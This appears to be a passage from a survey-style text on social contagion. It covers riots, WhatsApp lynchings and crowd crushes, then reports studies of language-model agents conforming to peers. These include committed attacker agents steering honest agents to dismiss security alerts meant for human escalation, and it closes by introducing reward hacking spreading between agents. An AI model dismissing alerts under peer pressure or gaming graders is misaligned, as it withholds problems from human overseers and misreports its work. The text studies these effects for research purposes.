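Brass's theory is hard to test, because whenever a quarrel comes to nothing, one can say that the specialists chose not to use it. The concentration of violence in certain cities gives it some support. Ashutosh Varshney found that eight Indian cities accounted for nearly half of all deaths in Hindu–Muslim riots between 1950 and 1995. But Varshney's explanation was that in the peaceful cities he studied, Hindus and Muslims belonged to the same business associations, unions and parties, which helped them stop rumours and keep order.

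Steven Wilkinson's *Votes and Violence* (2004) examines why the police in India stop some riots and not others. In a town with a close election, local politicians may gain from violence that makes Hindus vote as Hindus instead of by caste or class. But state governments control the police, and they have a reason to order officers to protect Muslims if they need Muslim votes or expect to need the support of parties that rely on those votes. Wilkinson found fewer riots in states where more parties competed seriously for power, because minority votes were more likely to matter there.

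Wilkinson's best-known example is Gujarat in 2002. After 59 people, most of them Hindu pilgrims and activists, died in a burning train, riots killed more than a thousand people in the state, mostly Muslims. Gujarat's government did not depend on Muslim voters. The news reached the whole country, yet most other states had little violence. Other differences between the states might also explain this contrast, including that the train burned in Gujarat. Researchers also rarely have direct evidence of the orders police receive. Wilkinson's results across many states and years are stronger evidence than this one case.

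Horowitz and Wilkinson partly explain different things. A rumour may explain why people wanted to attack on a particular night, while the police response they expected helps explain whether they tried and how long they continued.

### The WhatsApp killings

In 2017 and 2018, messages warning of child kidnappers spread through India on WhatsApp. One widely shared video of an apparent kidnapping by men on a motorcycle came from a Pakistani child-safety film, edited to remove the part where the men return the child. IndiaSpend, a data journalism site, counted 33 deaths in 69 attacks linked to kidnapping rumours between January 2017 and early July 2018.

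Many victims were strangers where they died, as Senechal de la Roche's theory predicts. On 1 July 2018, a crowd in Rainpada, a village in Maharashtra, killed five men from a nomadic community after a rumour that they had come to steal children. Two weeks later, in Karnataka, villagers made the same accusation against a group of visiting friends who had offered chocolates to local children. The friends drove away, but somebody sent a warning over WhatsApp, and people further along the road stopped their car. The crowd there killed Mohammed Azam, a software engineer in the group.

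These crowds seem to have formed in two steps. The general warnings circulated for days or weeks, so many people were suspicious before any stranger arrived. Then somebody accused a particular person, and a crowd gathered quickly. The first step resembles Weber's example of people opening umbrellas when it rains, because people could become suspicious from the messages alone, without copying anyone. Copying is more plausible in the second step, when people could see their neighbours beating someone, but no one has measured how many joined for that reason.

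Most of these killings show little sign of central planning, and police later arrested many people, unlike in most Southern lynchings. But the crowds relied on WhatsApp groups that already connected neighbouring villages and on residents who could block a road. In July 2018, WhatsApp responded by limiting Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. This could slow the spread of a warning, though it couldn't protect someone already surrounded by a crowd.

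### No leader and no structure

Authorities can change the outcome of a cascade without directing anyone in it. Suppose a sheriff tells people that he will stay home tonight whatever happens at the jail. Everyone outside the jail now has less to fear, so their thresholds fall.

In a crowd like those in Granovetter's examples, with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, participation stops below 1% if nobody has acted yet. If the sheriff's absence lowers every threshold by five percentage points, about 2% act at once, participation passes 10% by the sixth round, and nearly everyone has joined within nine rounds. Both crowds are leaderless, and in both people join because others have, but the difference in participation comes from the sheriff, who is outside the crowd.

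Contagion can therefore determine who joins a mob even when organisers and officials control how safe it is to join. The claim that a mob had no structure is much broader than the claim that it had no leader, because it covers the jail, the police, the courts and the people who spread the rumour as well as the mob's members.

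## Crowd crushes: deaths that nobody decides to cause

In a crowd crush, unlike a lynching or an ethnic riot, typically nobody wants to hurt anyone. Most of the victims die because they cannot breathe.

### How a crush kills

If a crowd squeezes people hard enough from front and back, their chests cannot expand and they cannot breathe in. This is compressive asphyxia. The engineer John Fruin wrote in 1993 that it causes virtually all crowd deaths, including those the news media blame on trampling. *Pressure modelling/analysis* quotes his figures for two deaths. In one, a load of 6,227 newtons, about the weight of 635 kilograms, killed someone in an estimated 15 seconds. In the other, 1,112 newtons, or the weight of 113 kilograms, took four to six minutes. Three people pushing can exert 1,370 newtons, so a few people leaning the same way for several minutes may be enough to kill.

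The load can come from people standing around the victim or from people lying on top. The Love Parade, a techno festival in Duisburg, Germany, in July 2010, is an example of the second. Twenty-one people died and more than 500 were injured on a crowded ramp. *Inside a Life-Threatening Crowd* (Sieben and Seyfried, 2023) analysed 136 of the roughly 900 statements that police took from visitors who had been on the lower part of the ramp. Witnesses mentioned breathing problems 61 times and fainting 60 times.

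People in a tightly packed crowd partly hold one another up. When someone faints and slides down, a hole opens. The people at its edge are still pushed from behind but have no one in front to lean against, so they fall in, followed by the people behind them. Witnesses described 30 to 40 people wedged together, in places more than eight deep. Many of these falls were slow. One witness described tilting gradually towards the ground under the weight of the people leaning on them.

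People at the back of a dense crowd cannot see a crush at the front. Even a tall person sees mostly heads, and the pressure is usually much lower at the back. Someone waiting there may take half a step forward whenever a gap appears, because it feels like progress. Hundreds of these half-steps compress the people in front, even though nobody has pushed.

### Density and loss of control

The table combines approximate figures from Fruin, Helbing and Mukerji (2012), in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, and The Guardian's *Risk of accidents in a moving crowd* (2022). The middle column gives the side length of the square each person would have if everyone shared the ground equally.

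| People per square metre | Space per person | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 cm square | People walk normally |
| 4 | 50 cm square | People in a moving crowd still have room to decide where to go |
| 6 | 41 cm square | Bodies are jammed together, and people can no longer choose where they go |
| 7 | 38 cm square | The crowd behaves almost like a fluid, and waves can carry people three metres or more |

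Fatal crushes often exceed the density in the last row of the table. Liang and colleagues simulated the Itaewon crush and found an average of 7.6 people per square metre and a maximum of almost 10.

These boundaries are not exact. It takes fewer large people to fill the same space, and parts of a crowd can be much denser than its average. A crowd also moves differently as it gets denser. At first people walk steadily. If more people arrive at a narrow place than can get through it, they begin to stop and start, and the stops travel backwards through the crowd. At still higher densities, the crowd can throw people about in all directions.

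### The Mina disaster of 2006

Video captured all three stages of the crush on 12 January 2006 at Mina, near Mecca, where pilgrims on the Hajj perform a ritual stoning. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* (2007), Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen used video of the plaza in front of the Jamarat Bridge to track people's positions and speeds over 45 minutes.

The pilgrims walked smoothly until 11:53, when the number of people getting through fell below 0.8 per second for each metre of width and stop-and-go waves began. The waves lasted more than 20 minutes. The researchers think people at the bottleneck alternated between stepping forward and waiting for a gap, and that the gaps travelled back through the crowd.

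At 12:19 the movement changed again. People were now so tightly packed that the crowd carried them forwards, backwards and sideways. Helbing and colleagues called this crowd turbulence. Forces passed from body to body and built up until they were suddenly released, much as stress is in an earthquake. Some people stumbled and fell, and others fell over them because those behind could not stop.

This happened on flat, fairly open ground, with no significant flow of people in the opposite direction. The crowd at Mina also never stopped completely, even at ten people per square metre, and the continued movement packed people still more tightly. Drivers in a traffic jam, by contrast, stop to avoid hitting the car in front.

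Density alone did not show Helbing and colleagues where and when the danger was greatest. They proposed a measure they called crowd pressure:

P = ρ × Var(v),

where ρ is the number of people per square metre and Var(v) is the variance of their velocities, or how much these differ from the average. A dense crowd that stands still has a crowd pressure of zero. So does one that moves along at a single speed in a single direction. The measure rises when people are close together and moving in conflicting ways.

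Turbulence began when the crowd pressure passed 0.02 per second squared, and people started to fall about ten minutes later, when the pressure peaked. At eight people per square metre, the pressure reaches that warning level when people's velocities typically differ from the average by only 5 centimetres per second. A guard watching a screen could easily miss this, but a computer could detect it in time for staff to slow arrivals or open another way out.

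Helbing and colleagues expect crowd pressure to rise with the force on people's chests, but it is not a measure of that force. The 0.02 figure also depends on the size of the area they averaged over, so it does not transfer directly to other sites. It comes from one disaster, with some support from the previous year, when the pressure at the same place stayed lower and there was no accident.

The Saudi authorities reorganised the next pilgrimage. They made the routes one-way, gave groups of pilgrims scheduled times and kept people from gathering on the plaza, and the stoning passed safely. But in 2015 another crush at the Hajj reportedly killed more than 2,400 people.

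### A crowd that moves in circles

Scientists can rarely film a crowd this dense from a good position, and they cannot ethically create one. The physicist Denis Bartolo and his group found a crowd that gathers every year at a known time. At noon on 6 July, more than 5,000 people pack a square in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. The group filmed them from nearby balconies in four different years for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (Gu, Guiselin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*.

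The average density rose steadily over the last hour to almost six people per square metre, and reached nine in places. Until about half an hour before noon, people made only small, unrelated movements. Then, at a density of 4.0 people per square metre (give or take 0.5), groups of hundreds began to move together. Each person was carried around a rough circle about once every 18 seconds. Groups circled clockwise and anticlockwise equally often. No music or signal set the rhythm, and 18 seconds is far longer than a step or any other natural movement of the body.

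Gu and colleagues found that the time a crowd takes to circle once is proportional to the width of the space. If a crowd 23 metres wide takes 18 seconds, one 10 metres wide should take about 8. After the opening, stewards split the crowd in two, and each half circled faster than the whole had.

To explain the circles, they treated the crowd as a single object that people's feet push along. Let u be how far the crowd has shifted from its resting position, v its velocity and p the push from the feet. Then

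dv/dt = −γv + p − ku,

dp/dt = −γₚp + γₚβv − α²(p × v) × p.

In the first equation, friction slows the crowd (−γv), the push from people's feet (p) drives it, and the walls press it back towards the middle like a spring (−ku). In the second, the push fades if nothing renews it (−γₚp). The term with β strengthens the push in whatever direction the crowd is already moving, and the last term turns the push away from that direction. As the push turns, the velocity keeps turning to follow it, so the crowd moves in a circle.

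Any small shift in the crowd dies away if β is less than γ + k/γₚ, but grows until the whole group is circling if β is greater. This resembles the test for a stable equilibrium in Granovetter's threshold model, except that the condition is about friction, walls and footing, and the equations involve no assumptions about what anyone wants.

Gu and colleagues' equations describe the crowd's movement well but don't explain how individuals produce it. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) presents a newer model that starts from individuals whose legs and bodies move in response to each other. Its simulated crowds also move in circles, completing one about every 12 seconds. The circling is well documented, but how people's bodies cause it is still an open question.

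The group then applied the same analysis to footage of the Love Parade, where they estimated a density of about eight people per square metre, and found the same circular motion. Its period fitted the rule for a space 11 metres wide. They concluded that these violent movements, which some researchers call crowd quakes, are periodic and not turbulent. Their evidence from Duisburg is two short clips that the organiser had released, which show the ramp before the deaths and which they could not correct for perspective. They did not reanalyse the Mina recordings, which show a crowd that was trying to get somewhere, unlike the one in Pamplona. The motion may be periodic in some crowds and turbulent in others, or it may be both at different moments in the same crowd.

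Safety staff could use a regular rhythm as an early warning. A group of several hundred people can weigh more than ten tonnes, and nobody can stop it once it is swinging across several metres. But the rhythm is visible on video while people are still moving less than the width of a body, and a program can detect it without tracking individuals.

The Pamplona crowd also shows that a density above four people per square metre is not enough by itself to cause deaths. People there came expecting to be squeezed, and the crowd dispersed after the ceremony, whereas people in Duisburg could not get out.

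### How the ramp at Duisburg filled up

The organisers held the 2010 Love Parade in a former freight yard between a railway and a motorway. Visitors entered a road tunnel from either end, met in the middle and walked up a ramp to the festival. Most people left by the same ramp. The organisers expected 90,000 people to arrive and 55,000 to leave in the busiest hour. Keith Still, a crowd-safety expert, later calculated that the narrowest part of the ramp could safely take about 52,000 people an hour in both directions combined.

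That explanation seems insufficient, because Helbing and Mukerji point out that far fewer people came through than the organisers had expected, and that no queue formed at the narrowest part until police blocked it. The trouble started at the top of the ramp. Fences had reduced the opening there from a planned 45 metres to 28, according to the court's expert, Jürgen Gerlach, whose findings Sieben and Seyfried summarise. New arrivals also stopped there to look at the music trucks. The trucks were supposed to draw people away from the ramp, but the crowd was so dense that the trucks had to keep stopping, which made it denser.

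The festival had also opened an hour late, so long queues were already waiting outside. Shortly before 16:00, police formed one line in each arm of the tunnel and a third across the middle of the ramp, to give the top of the ramp time to clear. The pressure of new arrivals forced them to give up both tunnel lines by about 16:20. The third line held for a few more minutes, with people trying to get in on one side and people trying to get out on the other. When it dissolved, the two crowds met and neither could move.

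High walls enclosed the lower ramp, and there were no working loudspeakers. The only ways out that people could see were a narrow staircase, some poles and a container that others were climbing. Many tried to reach them, and the crowd carried others there against their will. By then, space had opened up further along the ramp, but few people noticed. One visitor who noticed walked up to the festival and wondered why nobody else was doing the same.

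By about 16:35 the crowd was pushing people around uncontrollably, and within 15 minutes many had fallen. At 16:47 the organiser gave an interview calling the event a success. The first loudspeaker announcement on the ramp came at around 17:30. A criminal trial ended in 2020 without a verdict.

Researchers disagree about how much the staircase mattered. Helbing and Mukerji saw little movement towards it in video footage, and noted that most of the dead lay between it and the tunnel. Sieben and Seyfried concluded from witness statements that one of the two deadly piles of people formed at its foot. In either case, people were already trapped when they turned to the staircase as a way out.

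No single decision made the disaster inevitable. A wider opening at the top, separate routes in and out, or a loudspeaker at four o'clock might each have prevented it. Much of the responsibility lay with people outside the crowd, as it did with the sheriffs who failed to protect their prisoners, though in Duisburg those people were trying to keep everyone safe.

### Why "panic" and "stampede" mislead

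After a crush, news reports often call it a mass panic or a stampede. "Mass panic" suggests that people lost their reason and turned on one another, and "stampede" suggests that they ran. Both terms make the victims sound responsible. In Duisburg the crowd was barely moving forward when people died, and Helbing and Mukerji found no sudden rush in any direction. They argue that people panic because they are in danger of dying, whereas the usual explanation is that panic causes the deaths.

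The witness statements support them. Witnesses mentioned helping more often than any other behaviour, 140 times in all. They described lifting strangers who had fainted and passing them overhead to rescuers, sharing water, and shielding people on the ground. One man held an unconscious person upright for 10 to 20 minutes. Witnesses mentioned active pushing only 16 times, although Sieben and Seyfried suspect many thought it too obvious to mention.

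Some people did save themselves at others' expense. There were 20 mentions of people climbing over those who were still standing, all near the staircase, and another 20 of aggression such as hitting or biting. One woman admitted walking across other people's shoulders because she thought she would otherwise die. Those furthest from a visible way out do not seem to have done this, perhaps because they had nothing to gain.

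Survivors may prefer to remember kindness, and the people at the bottom of the piles could not give evidence. But the witnesses described their own behaviour and other people's in similar terms, which would be surprising if they were mainly trying to look good. They used the word "panic" 51 times, mostly to describe their own fear. When police officers suggested that a panicking crowd had caused the deaths, some witnesses firmly disagreed.

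The idea also persists in research. Liang and colleagues name escalating panic as one of the main causes of the Itaewon crush and cite the calls to the police as evidence. But the first caller gave a sensible warning at 18:34, more than three and a half hours before the crush.

Real stampedes do occur, as in Baghdad in 2005, when rumours of a suicide bomber set off a fatal rush. The spread of such a rumour is much closer to the cascades described earlier than anything that happened in Pamplona or at Mina.

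### A threshold nobody chooses to cross

Each person has their own threshold for choosing to join a riot, whereas the threshold in a crush is a crowd density that everyone in the same spot reaches together. Above that density, the crowd carries reluctant people as far as eager ones. People can still make small choices, such as moving with a wave instead of resisting it or holding up a neighbour, but they cannot choose to leave.

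Riots and crowd crushes also call for different responses. Police can sometimes stop a riot by changing what people expect to happen if they join. Changing people's minds does little in a crowd of eight people per square metre, because they already want to get out. Somebody has to stop others from coming in, or open a way out.

People copy one another in a crush. In Duisburg, many headed for the staircase because they had seen others climb it, and one witness thought that people began to climb over the crowd after seeing unconscious people passed overhead. Copying may have made the crush worse in places, but it did not create the conditions for it. In Itaewon, nobody had to imitate anyone to end up in the alley, and once people were there, pressure passed from body to body.

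A crush shows that many people can die at once without anyone intending harm, which is the part of the comparison that matters for AI agents. It is not evidence that harmful behaviour spreads from one person to the next.

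## How AI agents respond to what other agents choose

Thresholds are hard to measure in a riot, but researchers can get much closer to measuring them in AI agents. They can put the same question to a language model thousands of times, change only what the other agents have chosen, and record how often the model chooses what they chose. The result is a response curve, which shows how the probability that an agent chooses an action changes with the number of peers it has seen choose it. Many of the curves measured so far are for choices that break no rule, such as which name to use for something or which opinion to support.

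### From thresholds to response curves

The table shows a response curve from Magistrali and Shani's *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026). Their agents could each escalate a simulated security alert to a human or dismiss it. Each agent remembered what its last five partners had done.

| Dismissals among the last five partners' choices | Probability that the agent dismissed the alert |
|---|---|
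| 0 | 21% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 5 | 66% |

In Granovetter's model, F(x) is the share of people with thresholds of x or less. A response curve is used the same way. If 60% of a large population of agents has chosen an action, and the response curve gives 70% at that point, about 70% will choose it next. The rest of the arithmetic is also the same. Equilibria occur where the curve meets the diagonal, and the curve's slope there is used to test whether they are stable.

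In Granovetter's model, F(x) rises because people have different thresholds. A response curve for AI agents can rise even if every agent is a copy of the same model, because a language model's output is partly random and the copies have seen different inputs. Some copies may therefore join while others do not. They are more like the people in Macy and Evtushenko's model, who behave slightly erratically, than those in Granovetter's, who always join when their threshold is reached.

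Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, estimated thresholds for people and language models facing the same kinds of choice. In two earlier surveys of nearly 300 people each, participants had chosen between energy policies or between messaging apps. Each option's description included the share of the participant's peers who already supported the policy or used the app. Feng and colleagues gave similar choices to agents running on five models, and told each agent to impersonate a participant. Many people had very low or very high thresholds, but the agents' thresholds were mostly low. In simulations on real social networks, replacing 20% of the people with GPT-3.5 agents more than doubled the number who switched to a new app, but raised support for an energy policy by only 14%.

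These choices were hypothetical, and an agent has less to lose than a person. Someone who switches to a new messaging app has to learn how to use it and may lose touch with friends who stay behind, while an agent playing that person only names an option.

### When a majority forms

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested whether agents could agree on one of two meaningless labels, such as k and z, when they had no reason to prefer either. At each step, one agent saw the label each of the other agents supported, then chose which one to support. Agents had no memory and were not shown their own previous choice.

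Let m be the first label's lead, meaning its share of the agents minus the second label's share. If 60 of 100 agents support the first label and 40 the second, m is 0.2. For nearly all the models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first label was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they follow even a tiny majority. This is the same curve as in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, with everyone's threshold set at 50%. Their usual setting corresponds to β = 5.

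If every agent chooses again, the expected new lead is P(m) − [1 − P(m)], which equals tanh(βm). For a small lead, tanh(βm) is almost exactly βm, so a lead of 0.1 grows to about 0.15 if β is 1.5 and shrinks to about 0.08 if β is 0.8. Agreement therefore requires β to be above 1. The table shows two large populations that each start with 55% of the agents on one side.

| Round | Share on the leading side, β = 1.5 | Share on the leading side, β = 0.8 |
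|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 61% | 53% |
| 4 | 72% | 52% |
| 6 | 85% | 51% |
| 8 | 91% | 51% |
| 10 | 93% | 51% |

With β = 1.5, the lead stops growing at m ≈ 0.86, with 93% of the agents on one side, because tanh(1.5 × 0.86) is also about 0.86. With β = 0.8, the population returns to an even split from any starting point, even if 90% of agents began on one side. The agents in the experiment chose one at a time, which changes the path but not where the population settles. An even split is also an equilibrium when β is above 1, but it is unstable, so which label most agents end up choosing depends on chance.

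Complete agreement requires a higher β. Even when everyone else agrees, each agent still picks the other label with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents will have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

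For most of these models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement would become very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) found that the limit arose because the models misread long lists. When he added the tally to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped falling. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, could identify a slight majority without the tally. Group size alone may therefore not stop recent models from reaching agreement.

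### Opinions that a model already favours

Models do have leanings on most real questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and added a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

With a bias of h = 0.2, an agent behaves as if ten more agents in every hundred had switched to the side it favours.

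A population can then get stuck on the option it does not favour. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they began evenly divided. When 90% of them began with "biological sex classification", they stayed with it in nearly all the runs. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", agents running on the same model always returned to renewable energy.

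A population can get stuck on the opinion its agents are biased against only if that bias is small compared with the pull of the majority, β. By the researchers' formula, the bias must be below about 0.14 when β is 1.5 and below about 0.43 when β is 3, so agents that conform more can stay stuck despite a stronger bias. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

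The researchers also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. With 50 ordinary agents, 35 stubborn ones were enough to reverse the majority on gender, and it stayed reversed after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. In some other cases, a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the population was enough for a lasting reversal.

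De Marzo and colleagues call these reversals collective misalignment. They apply the term whenever a population settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start, even if the choice is as harmless as pizza or pasta. The agents saw only two short phrases and a list of what others had picked. An agent that follows the majority under those conditions might not do so when it has its own evidence to weigh.

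### Twelve agents and a security alert

Magistrali and Shani gave their agents such evidence. In each run, 12 agents repeatedly judged the same alert about a data transfer. Each round had 12 random pairings, and both partners chose before seeing the other's choice. Their instructions were to escalate if there was real uncertainty and to dismiss if the evidence fully explained the alert. Under the prompt, they would also gain 100 points for matching their partner's choice and lose 50 for differing. Because the prompt rewarded agreement, the experiment tested which choice the agents would agree on. All of them ran on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

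Working together changed the agents' judgement even when nobody was trying to influence them. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor log entry was still missing or had arrived late. An agent working alone had a 39% chance of dismissing the alert with the missing entry and a 34% chance of dismissing the one with the late entry. In groups, the chances were about 26% and 54%. Testing agents one at a time would have missed most of the gap between the two alerts that appeared in groups.

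The researchers then replaced some of the 12 with a committed minority that always chose to dismiss, and usually gave an expert-sounding reason. They had made their forecasts beforehand, using only logs from periods without attackers. From these logs they worked out how often agents dismissed the alert after seeing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals. If there are k attackers and the honest agents dismiss at rate m, the chance that a remembered partner dismissed is about

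φ = [(12 − k)m + k] / 12.

This gives the probability of each possible memory, and the logs give the dismissal rate for each memory. Averaging those rates, weighted by the probabilities, gives the honest agents' next dismissal rate. The forecast is the value of m for which this next rate equals m, as in Granovetter's equilibrium. With four attackers, it is 65.4%. If honest agents dismiss at that rate, about 77% of the choices in their memories are dismissals, and with such memories they again dismiss 65.4% of the time.

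| Attackers among the 12 | Forecast dismissal rate of the honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecasts were off by less than one percentage point, but the test was easy to pass. Magistrali and Shani had counted any forecast within five points as a success, and guessing 65% every time would also have passed, though with an average error five times as large. In ten later tests with up to 48 agents, every forecast was within five points, but all the forecasts for groups under attack were about three points too high.

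The method did much worse for the alert with the missing log entry. With six attackers, it predicted that the honest agents would dismiss the alert about 43% of the time after five rounds and 48% after thirty, but the measured rates were 58% and 60%. The logs contained only 11 decisions by agents that had just seen five dismissals, a situation that becomes common during an attack. It may therefore be hard to predict from records of quiet periods how agents will behave under pressure they have rarely faced.

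The other agents' dismissal rate rose without a sudden jump as the number of attackers grew. Five attackers, more than 40% of the group, raised it from about 54% to 68%. The effect wore off after the attackers were removed. In another test, Magistrali and Shani replaced six attackers with new honest agents after either 5 or 30 rounds. In the 30th round after the replacement, the average dismissal rate was 53% in both cases, within about a point of where it had started.

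This steadiness fits the slope test, because the fitted curve for the whole group has a slope of about 0.47 near the normal dismissal rate. Any disturbance there shrinks by roughly half each time the agents respond to it. In the populations that stayed on the wrong side in the 2026 opinion experiment, agents followed the majority closely enough to create a second stable equilibrium. Whether a group of agents recovers from an attack depends on the shape of the response curve, which varies with the model and the question.

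Individual runs moved a good deal, which the averages don't show. Only five of the eight runs in each condition finished within five points of their starting level. In four other runs the attackers left without being replaced, and all four groups later had another spell in which at least three-quarters of the agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. Such spells also occasionally happened without any attackers.

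Letting honest agents see one another's reasons had mixed effects. In one test with three attackers, it almost eliminated the rise in dismissals. In another with six, dismissals rose by about 3 percentage points when agents saw genuine reasons and by 14 when they saw random words of the same length. But even with no attackers, agents that saw genuine reasons dismissed the alert 62% of the time, compared with 37% for those that saw random words. Groups that saw genuine reasons therefore reached a sustained majority for dismissal sooner, although the attackers influenced them less.

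### How large a minority has to be

In the 2018 experiment, people had to agree on names, and a committed minority could change the group's choice once it reached about a quarter of the members. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar naming game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), and the agents settled on shared names without central direction. The group sometimes came to prefer one name even though the agents had not shown that preference individually. Committed minorities could overturn the agreed name, but *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size they needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

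The size of the committed group needed to change a population's choice also depends on which name is replacing which, so these agents have no single threshold like the one-quarter figure for humans. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the responses of four models to calculate the size needed in very large populations for every pair of eight emotion words. For one pair, a committed group of 3% could move a population of DeepSeek agents from the first word to the second, but moving it back took more than 63%. Some switches needed no committed agents, and others were impossible with any number of them.

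A minority too small to replace one word with another directly may still succeed by promoting a third word first, but fewer than one in ten of these two-step routes required a smaller total commitment than the direct switch. Adding a third word to the options, without anyone promoting it, lowered the requirement more often. Testing an established convention against one rival at a time can therefore make the convention look more secure than it is.

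In the naming game, the committed agents could often leave early and the population would finish switching without them. Magistrali and Shani's agents went back to their old level once the committed agents left. Both experiments gave 100 points for a match and took away 50 for a mismatch, so the reward can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that one name is as good as another, while the facts of the alert stay the same and keep leading the agents back to their earlier choices. The experiments also used different models and memory lengths.

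A group's results can change suddenly without its agents having reached a tipping point. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had five agents choose between a joint project, which paid off only if at least three took part, and a smaller guaranteed reward. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them. When it reversed four of the five, the project succeeded 12% of the time, whereas the agents' original choices would have made it succeed 78% of the time. The reversals themselves caused most of the collapse, and the agents had become only somewhat less willing to cooperate.

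### Does it matter who sees whom?

Two papers from October 2026 appear to report opposite results. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks and had them play the naming game with 11 pairs of words. The agents followed response rules that earlier researchers had extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On the network with the most uneven connections, the position of the committed agents made a large difference.

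| Where the committed agents were | Median share needed to change the name |
|---|---|
| At the best-connected positions | 3% |
| At random positions | 16% |
| At the least-connected positions | 35% |

Agents with many connections take part in more interactions, so their choices enter more memories. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, a randomly placed minority needed fewer members on sparse networks than in a population where everybody could meet everybody. This resembles Watts's result that dense networks resist small groups of instigators. Llama showed the opposite pattern when the committed agents were promoting the word it was less likely to choose.

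Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in factual claims after hearing another agent's. The claims included common myths, such as the goldfish's three-second memory. He then used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. How well connected the network was explained almost none of the variation in the population's final beliefs. Those beliefs depended instead on each model's own drift towards or away from a claim and on the wording of the messages. Populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims on every kind of network.

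Committed agents also had less influence in Dhayalkar's simulations. He fixed up to 10% of the agents at 95% confidence in the claim. This moved the population's average confidence by at most 15 percentage points, but made agreement much rarer. For one model, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 91% to 17%. He concludes that committed agents split a population instead of winning it over. Some of this fall may come from how he measured agreement, because he counted a population as agreeing only if the spread of its confidence was small. If that spread included the committed agents, a population with a tenth of its agents fixed at 95% would fail the test whenever all the others agreed on a figure below about 55%.

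Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In the naming game, agents earn points for matching and neither word is true or false, so an agent's choice depends heavily on which agents it has met. With a factual claim, agents aren't rewarded for agreeing, and a model that drifts strongly ends up with much the same position whoever its neighbours are. The models also differed, and most of Dhayalkar's were much smaller.

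The results are also closer than the titles suggest. Passaro and colleagues found that the network changed which word won in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. Their networks mainly affected how fast agents agreed and how easily a minority could overturn the result. On their most uneven network, a randomly placed minority typically had to be 16% of the population to overturn it, so Dhayalkar's limit of 10% would often have been too low there as well. Dhayalkar varied how well connected the whole network was, which doesn't test whether an attacker gains by taking the best-connected positions.

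### Agreeing in public

Conformity can also preserve a norm that most people privately reject but follow because they think the others accept it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it is closely related to the hidden dissent in Kuran's account of revolutions. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tested for it in groups of 20 agents discussing a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. YS prompted 16 agents with reasons to oppose the policy and the other four with reasons to support it. YS also told the opponents that most others seemed to be in favour, and that they themselves wanted to fit in.

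Across 100 scenarios and eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents conformed in public. YS scored their statements by keywords and counted neutral remarks as conforming, so these figures include agents that avoided taking a side. The prompt gave the opponents both their beliefs and their wish to fit in, so much of this conformity is unsurprising. But when YS removed the wish to fit in and the claim about what others thought, 52% to 92% still conformed.

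YS then added a message from a dissenter who admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same. YS counted a cascade when open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. The message set off a cascade in 48% of the scenarios for GPT-4o and in at most 26% for seven of the models. It never set one off for Kimi-K2.7.

YS suggests that simulated societies may be more stable than human ones, in which a single dissenter has sometimes set off rapid change. But human examples such as the Arab Spring are famous because they succeeded, and many other lone dissenters got no response. Either way, the result fits a threshold model. If sixteen agents all oppose a policy but each needs to hear three or four others object before objecting too, one objection will change nothing.

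## Does rule-breaking spread from one AI agent to another?

Adopting a name because other agents use it breaks no rule, and researchers have only recently tested whether agents also copy one another in doing things their instructions forbid. Most of this work concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

Two papers from November 2026 give very different impressions of how easily reward hacking spreads. In one, agents that rarely cheated without an example usually cheated after seeing one. In the other, a teammate's admission of cheating raised the rate by about three percentage points.

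### A test that honest code cannot pass

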